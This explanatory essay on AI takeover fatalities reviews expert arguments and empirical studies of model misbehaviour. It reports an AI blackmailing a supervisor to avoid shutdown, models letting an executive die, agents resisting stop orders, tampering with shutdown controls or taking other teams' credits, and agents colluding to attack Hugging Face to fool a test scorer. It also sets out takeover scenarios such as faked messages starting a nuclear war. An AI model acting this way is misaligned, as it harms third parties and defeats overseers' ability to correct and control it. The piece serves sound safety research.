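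No one designed people to be kind, yet Christiano thinks they would devote more than a millionth of their resources to protecting weaker creatures. Developers train AI systems to imitate people and to please them, which seems at least as likely to produce some kindness. A mind also tends to have a jumble of preferences from many sources, and the more preferences it has, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of their total weight favours people. Training would be unlikely to remove such a small preference, because it would barely affect the system's performance. Christiano accepted one exception, that long training on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap would eventually eliminate it.

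Soares replied that there are many ways to care about people, and that most of them would not keep us alive and well. A machine that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. If it granted adults' wishes literally, perhaps only the most careful would survive. It might also prefer to replace people with something similar that it liked better. He thinks that people who met a young alien civilisation would likewise probably teach it about friendship instead of giving it whatever it wanted.

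This objection seems stronger against a machine that wants to improve people's lives than against one that would rather not kill them, because not killing someone requires fewer decisions about what is good for them. Soares said he might not put his confidence above 90 per cent. Christiano still gave a takeover about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people.

Another objection is that caring slightly about something doesn't mean devoting a small share of your resources to it. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives the example of a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. She buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of her fruit budget on apples. Similarly, suppose a machine values every additional galaxy equally, and values humanity's survival as much as one galaxy. It wouldn't wait a year to save people, because it would lose four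 galaxies, but it might wait a month and lose a third of one.

Greenblatt answers that he means a different kind of caring, in which the machine gives up a tiny share of what it has, however rich it becomes. He thinks people often care in this way. Even someone who usually judges actions by their total benefits probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. That seems true of people, but nobody can yet predict whether a superintelligence's preferences would work the same way.

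Greenblatt also thinks the machine might spare people as part of a trade with someone else. If it met aliens who cared about humanity, they could offer it something in return. He includes acausal trade, in which parties that can't communicate each do something the other wants because they predict that the other will do the same. When asked, he said about 60 per cent of his hope rested on trade and 40 per cent on the machine's own preferences. Commenters objected that aliens might want people for a zoo, or be satisfied with stored brain scans, which the machine could make before destroying everyone's bodies.

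### When days matter

A machine would lose very little by waiting only if it had no rivals left. A lone machine that waited a month would lose about one part in 60 billion of what it could reach. If two equally strong machines were both doubling their industry every year, one that waited a month would end up about 6 per cent smaller than the other. That loss is billions of times larger, and it could decide a close war. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover.

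A war between two such machines might kill people even if both machines would have preferred to spare them. The machines could agree to protect people, but each would need to trust the other to keep the agreement. A war could also give them a reason to seize farms and power stations they would otherwise have left alone.

A system that was still trying to seize control would have different reasons to kill. It might threaten to release a disease and then carry out the threat, or kill opponents it was too weak to guard. Greenblatt thinks that having many rogue systems in different situations makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from mass deaths. Failed attempts to seize control could also kill many people.

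One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* fears that an AI could start a nuclear war with faked messages and rebuild afterwards with a few robots. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity. He also points out that coups usually kill few people, because avoiding bloodshed often helps the plotters. Other commenters reply that human plotters want a population to rule and countries to trade with, while a machine may want neither. The reply is fair if the machine has robots to do its work. But a machine that still depended on people would have a reason to keep the death toll down, and mass killing could provoke the survivors to fight back before the machine was secure.

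### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt expects that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die. He puts the chance of extinction in that case at about 25 per cent. By extinction he means that the takeover leads to everyone's death within 300 years. He also counts as death some changes that leave a person alive, such as rewiring someone's brain without consent until they have wildly different preferences.

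Greenblatt considers three causes:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Deaths more broadly |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| A wish to kill people or change them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people on average |

The estimate for industrial expansion starts from an 85 per cent chance that the machine has at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares about them or because someone pays it. It then assumes a 20 per cent chance that a small motive isn't enough. The machine might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, or might be racing a rival. It might also never get round to protecting people, since organisations often neglect their smallest priorities. Multiplying 85 per cent by 80 per cent gives a 68 per cent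 chance that a small motive exists and is enough, rounded to 70. That leaves a 30 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, which falls to 25 per cent after allowing for machines that care more than slightly or don't want to expand quickly.

The three causes add up to roughly a 25 per cent chance of extinction. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected death toll to about half of all people.

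The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent chance that the machine would care at least a little about people, including because of trade. A commenter on the Redwood Research page can't go above 10 to 15 per cent. Using 12.5 per cent, the midpoint of that range, and leaving the rest of the first calculation unchanged lowers the chance that people have enough protection from 68 per cent to 10. Industry would then kill a large share of humanity in about nine cases out of ten. No experiment has measured the chance that the machine would care, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

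In the later comments, he is somewhat more pessimistic. He gives about a 35 per cent chance that the machine itself would care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on people. He raises the chance that rapid industrial growth kills most people to about 35 per cent, and puts the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25 per cent.

### Whether history is reassuring

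A more hopeful argument starts from the observation that most living things with conflicting goals cooperate, avoid one another or ignore one another. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves walk among their young, which the wolves could easily eat. The wolves catch rodents more easily near the monkeys, and zoologists suspect that the wolves keep other predators away. People could wipe out bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. Swimmers avoid jellyfish, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton.

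Rival gangs and companies also tend to divide up markets when they would lose too much by trying to destroy each other. On this view, a superintelligence would be better at killing people, but also better at avoiding them and finding ways to cooperate. Greater ability alone would therefore be no reason to expect a worse outcome than is usual in nature.

The examples show that a conflict of goals need not end in extermination, but counting only present relationships leaves out the species that people have already destroyed. Most kinds of large land mammal in Australia and the Americas died out after people arrived. Climate change probably contributed, though scientists still argue over how much. These animals are a closer parallel to humanity's position than plankton are, because a newcomer with greater abilities had arrived on their land.

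Many of the peaceful cases also depend on limits to what the stronger side can do. Gangs leave each other alone partly because both can retaliate. Plankton have survived human indifference mainly because people haven't yet changed the oceans enough to destroy them. Orangutans have fared worse because people clear their forests for palm oil, mostly without any hostility toward them. A machine's indifference to people would likewise become more destructive as its industry grew.

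As a computer becomes more capable, it can leave other creatures alone more easily, but their land also becomes more useful to it. For example, cheaper robots would make a wheat field more valuable as a power station. There is no reason to assume that these two effects would cancel out.

Averages over species can also hide enormous numbers of deaths. People kill vast numbers of mosquitoes every year, but mosquitoes survive as a group, so anyone counting only extinctions would call this coexistence. If a superintelligence treated people the same way, humanity might survive, but billions of people could still die.

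Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects past cases that might help estimate the risk from superhuman AI, while acknowledging that such AI is in a real sense unprecedented. The estimate depends heavily on which cases one chooses. The risk looks fairly low if people are compared to bees, but high if they are compared to the giant ground sloths of the Americas.

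## What present AI systems show about motives

Present AI systems may be a better guide to a superintelligence's motives than bees or ground sloths. Companies may well build a superintelligence with similar methods, and researchers can already put today's systems in situations where the AI would gain something by harming people.

Heylighen thinks a language model's goals come from its users' prompts, so it would protect itself only if a prompt gave it a reason to. Omohundro thinks almost any goal gives a machine reasons to survive and gather resources, so it would sometimes resist shutdown, or harm someone, because doing so helps with its task. Christiano thinks training may well leave models with at least a slight concern for people, and Heylighen thinks they absorb human values from text. If this concern is real, it should stay much the same however a researcher words the question.

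Heylighen and Omohundro could both explain why an agent would resist being switched off in the middle of a job, since resisting helps it finish the job it was given in the prompt. They disagree about how far it would go. Heylighen expects the values it learned from human writing to stop it from hurting anyone, whereas Omohundro thinks even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. Neither would expect an agent to fight to survive when it had no job left, and that behavior would suggest something more like an animal's instinct.

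### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of how 16 models behaved as assistants in fictional companies. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the study's best-known case. Claude 4 could infer from emails it had access to that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

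Another scenario tested whether models would let someone die. An executive was trapped in a room running out of oxygen, and the model could save him by reporting the emergency. According to *I must delete the evidence* (2026), models often didn't report it. Anthropic's researchers themselves called the scenario "highly improbable".

In both cases the model seems to have used harm as a means to an end, because it had nothing to gain from the harm except staying in use or protecting its assigned goal. The cases also count against Heylighen's claim that killing people would never be a plausible next step for a language model, since human writing makes it plausible in these scenarios. Details like an affair and a five o'clock deadline tend to matter later in a thriller, and a model trained on thousands of thrillers may simply write what usually comes next.

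A real supervisor would get the same email even if the model was only playing a part, but the distinction affects what we should predict. A model playing a villain should stop when the story changes, while one motivated to stay in use should look for ways to do so in any story.

Newer models seem to behave better in these particular scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a small repeat of the blackmail scenario and of another in which the model could spy for a rival company. With an ordinary prompt, the models refused both, so the researchers could not test their prediction that making a model describe the consequences before it acted would reduce harmful actions. Developers may have trained the behaviour away. The models may also have learned about a famous test from their training data, in which case their refusals are weak evidence of what they would do in an unfamiliar situation.

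### Orders to stop

Researchers first studied shutdown by asking models about it. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and models with more training from human ratings more often preferred to avoid shutdown. In the 2026 paper's test, a small model chooses between "keep" and "stop", and the paper warns that choosing "keep" does not show that a model has a motive to survive.

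Palisade Research, a non-profit group, gave 13 AI models a list of maths problems, which they had to request one at a time. Partway through, they were warned that the next request would shut them down. A model counted as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

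Palisade then told the models to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 2 per cent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when the instruction gave shutdown priority over the current task, but only 2 per cent of the time when it gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a fairly innocent explanation for these rates. They told three leading models that the way to allow the shutdown was to keep requesting problems, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the shutdown was meant to wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted more. The original instructions had probably left it unclear whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown, and the clearer instruction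 resolved this.

Thorstad adds that the test involved no serious harm and only one kind of task, so it can't show that a model would resist shutdown when its actions threatened a catastrophe. He also says the problem was largely with Grok 4. That is true of the results after the extra instructions were added, but before that, all three models resisted nearly every time.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tried to make the test more realistic. They took recordings of AI agents at work, cut each one off at ten different points, inserted an order to stop at each point, and asked a model to continue from there. With six versions of the order, 50 recordings from each of three collections, and seven models, this made 63,000 tests. Two collections came from standard programming tests and the third from real software developers' sessions. The models could check a digital signature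 to find out whether the order came from the authorised operator.

The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on one set of programming tests, 3.6 per cent on the other and 1.4 per cent in the developers' sessions. The table shows the set with the 3.6 per cent rate. Its last column comes from a separate experiment, in which Biyani and colleagues hid false orders to stop in files that the agents read, so an agent that stopped had made a mistake.

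| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check available | Stopped for a false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

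Some apparent resistance is caution about who is giving the order. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the orders it could not check, but it obeyed only one of the 32 false ones. Gemini hardly ever resisted, but almost anyone could have stopped it.

Caution doesn't explain all the failures, because in the developers' sessions 61 per cent of them came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the order was genuine. When models gave a reason, it was often that the task came first or was nearly finished. In one version of the order, the model was told that it had used 95 per cent of its computing budget and must stop. Kimi took this as a reason to hurry, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

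In all three collections, the models obeyed the message that the task had been cancelled more reliably than any other order. In the developers' sessions they failed to obey it 0.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.7 per cent for a plain request to stop. One would expect this if they kept going for the sake of the task, because cancelling it removes the reason to continue. An agent with a survival instinct would have had just as much reason to resist. However, the cancellation message may simply have been clearer than the others, and a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Still, these results and DeepMind's suggest that the models were trying to finish their work rather than stay alive.

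### Rules that stand in the way of a job

If agents resist shutdown to complete their tasks, we should expect them to break other rules too when that helps, and to do so more often when it helps more. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested this on ten models with seven office-like tasks. In one task, an agent has to finish some analyses before the computer it is using is taken out of service. It can request an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls. In another, a department's cloud services are about to slow down for lack of funds, and the agent can apply for more money or take another team's credits without approval.

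Each task had eight versions that differed, for example, in whether anyone was watching, how much was at stake and whether the rules allowed the shortcut. With three runs of each version, the total was 1,680. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those 86, and the other eight models took the shortcut in about 2 per cent of their runs.

When the permitted procedure was blocked, so that the agents could finish only by breaking a rule, the rate of rule-breaking rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling them that success was critical had no comparable effect. This fits Omohundro's account and the calculation for Russell's coffee robot, in which a machine harms someone only if it gains enough by doing so. But the totals imply that the agents still followed the rules in at least 70 per cent of these runs, although this meant failing the task.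 They either cared about the rules or had learned a habit of following them.

The cost-of-maintenance argument assumes an agent that tries to use as few resources as possible. These agents mostly didn't behave that way, since they often followed a slow official procedure when a quick shortcut was available. A superintelligence like these agents might leave people alone because of a rule, even when replacing them would take fewer resources. An agent trained hard enough to finish its tasks might lose that restraint.

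Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues kept the tasks ordinary so that the models would be less likely to recognise a test or play a role. They avoided dramatic threats of replacement and didn't hint at the shortcut in the instructions. They counted only what the agents did, not what the agents wrote about it. They cite a study by Hopman and colleagues that found similarly low rates of scheming in realistic settings, but also found that agents were very sensitive to a few lines in the prompt encouraging them to act independently. The high rates in earlier experiments therefore probably reflect what models can be led to do more than what they usually do.

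### How models value human lives

Obeying rules is different from caring about people, and some researchers have tried to measure the second directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked 23 models which of two states of the world they preferred, swapping the order of the options to cancel out any habit of choosing the first. They then gave each outcome an average value *μ* and a variance *σ*<sup>2</sup>, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

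Φ((*μ*<sub>x</sub> − *μ*<sub>y</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>x</sub><sup>2</sup> + *σ*<sub>y</sub><sup>2</sup>))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If *μ*<sub>x</sub> is higher by exactly the value of the square root, it is 84 per cent.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. The largest showed circular preferences, choosing *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*, less than 1 per cent of the time. To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the value of saving *N* people from a given group to *a* ln *N* + *b*, so that going from 10 people to 100 adds as much value as going from 100 to 1,000. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also appeared to value its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

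If models really ranked people like this, it would weaken the hope that they had learned to care about everyone. But the size of the preferences depends heavily on the wording. In the original experiment, a model might be asked whether it prefers that 600 Christians or 500 Muslims are saved from an illness, without being told what happens to the others. When one critic reran part of the experiment with the published code and stated that the others would die, GPT-4o's preference for Japanese over American lives fell from about 6:1 to 1.7:1.

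The models' apparent selfishness may also come from a misunderstanding. In a smaller test, the critic found that GPT-4o-mini valued extra years of healthy life for "you" far more than for "you" described as an AI assistant. The model may have taken the first "you" to mean a person. The study's first author accepted that the models have no single scale of values. He said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one. He maintained that the models still have values in a meaningful sense, though these depend on how much the model can think.

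The critic's results make GPT-4o look fairer, but they also make its concern for people look less stable, because a small change in wording had a large effect. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) test whether such preferences affect behaviour at all. They gave seven models writing tasks, such as essays and grant proposals, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes highly, such as saving many lives, and others low. Judges compared the pieces without knowing which outcome the model had been promised.

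When the models worked towards an outcome they preferred, their work won 51.2 per cent of comparisons, no better than chance. When they were told to try hard, it won 76.8 per cent, so they had room to improve. A model's stated preference for saving lives is weak evidence that it cares about them if it makes no extra effort to save them. Likewise, a model that says it prefers one nationality to another may never act on that preference.

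More encouragingly, the models seemed to hold back when winning would fund something plainly harmful. Their work then won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work for which no outcome was mentioned. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study in which models' preferences matched their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed effects, or none, on how well they performed tasks. Models may have something like a reluctance to help with harm without a similar desire to do good. A superintelligence of that kind might refuse an order to kill people but do little to stop its own industry from killing them.

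### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

The most informative case so far comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks, not studying their motives. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra, who both work at METR, and Greenblatt studied what the agents wrote.

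Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by accident, and they wanted to pass anyway. They believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they wanted to find out how it worked and how to fool it. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 cited getting information about the scorer or access to it as a reason, and 89 were looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. Most had several reasons. The main reason seemed to be the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. An AI system classified the agents' reasons, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely.

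The agents attacked a real company to get around an obstacle that didn't exist. They thought OpenAI's scorer read the records, but it didn't, so they could have passed with answers they already had.

This is what we would expect from Omohundro's argument. The agents had nothing against Hugging Face, and they attacked it to help with a goal that came from their instructions. The attack also fits Heylighen's discussion of reward hacking. It fits his hopes for learned values less well, because the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and sometimes asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it thought that would be manipulative. The investigators found a handful of agents that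 considered alerting a human, but none that did.

The agents showed little sign of an instinct to survive. Several joined experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. One that had little chance of passing its own task reasoned that sacrificing itself was "rational". Nobody had told the agents to help one another, but the investigators found many cases in which they did so with no benefit to their own tasks. Neither Heylighen nor Omohundro describes this motive. The agents' loyalty to one another made the attack larger, and over 90 per cent of those active on the message board joined in once it was under way. A population of agents can therefore do things that tests on one agent at a time would not predict, which matters for a machine made of many agents spread across the internet.

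The attack also weakens the usual objections to experiments, because the agents were not playing a fictional villain and the victim was real. The agents recognised that they were being tested and behaved badly in order to pass, whereas the common worry is that models behave well only because they recognise a test. The circumstances were unusual, however, because the agents had been told to find and exploit software weaknesses, many had impossible tasks, and some ran for days.

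OpenAI searched the records itself for severe deception. Its researchers told the investigators that they had found nothing notable so far, though they hadn't finished. Wijk and colleagues likewise found that the agents often tried to get past automatic checks but rarely tried to hide from people, though they say their searches could have missed a few serious cases. Agents planning to escape human control would probably have tried harder to deceive the people in charge.

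Giving her personal view on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the incident a "major warning shot" and said it might be the last. How worrying it is depends partly on open questions. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The July records don't show whether an agent that will attack a company's computers to pass a test would also be willing to hurt someone for the same reason.

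### From today's agents to a superintelligence

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of the traits that could let an AI escape human control, such as deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole trait and would apply outside the laboratory. They concluded that loss of control was "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious weaknesses, not that it is unlikely.

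No study scored highly on whether its results apply outside the laboratory, which was the greatest weakness. Uuk and colleagues rated self-preservation as weakly plausible, based on few studies in narrow settings. The two studies of copying had conflicting results. The team thinks its selection probably exaggerates the danger, because it chose studies partly for their influence and striking results attract more attention than dull ones. The selection also covers only models released up to the middle of 2025, so it excludes the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

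Weak evidence from present systems doesn't refute the theory that a more capable machine would seek power. As Uuk and colleagues point out, power-seeking might appear only at a level of ability nobody has tested. Turner and colleagues' theorems don't apply to today's agents, which don't reliably choose the best action. Present agents also have little to gain by fighting people, because they would almost certainly lose. Good behaviour now could come from concern for people, from habit or from a lack of opportunity, and these causes would lead to very different behaviour in a machine that could win.

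The trends are also mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force, but also less willing to have their values changed. Both findings are based on the models' stated preferences, which may not predict their behavior. More capable machines might cheat less, since they could finish more of their tasks honestly. The agents in July cheated mostly because they couldn't do their assigned tasks. But people would presumably give a superintelligence harder tasks, and some of those would be impossible too.

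Low rates are also less reassuring for a machine with many copies. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to stop in only 0.3 per cent of the tests shown in the table. If a thousand copies each got one order to stop, and each had an independent 0.3 per cent chance of ignoring it, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one kept running. Today the operator can cut that copy off, but a single copy of a superintelligence might be able to restart the others.

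Experiments may never answer some of these questions well. Uuk and colleagues argue that realistic tests for the most dangerous traits might be too dangerous to run responsibly. Nobody could safely give a machine control of the world's farms and power stations to find out whether it would keep people alive. A simulation would be safer, but a superintelligence would probably know it was in one.
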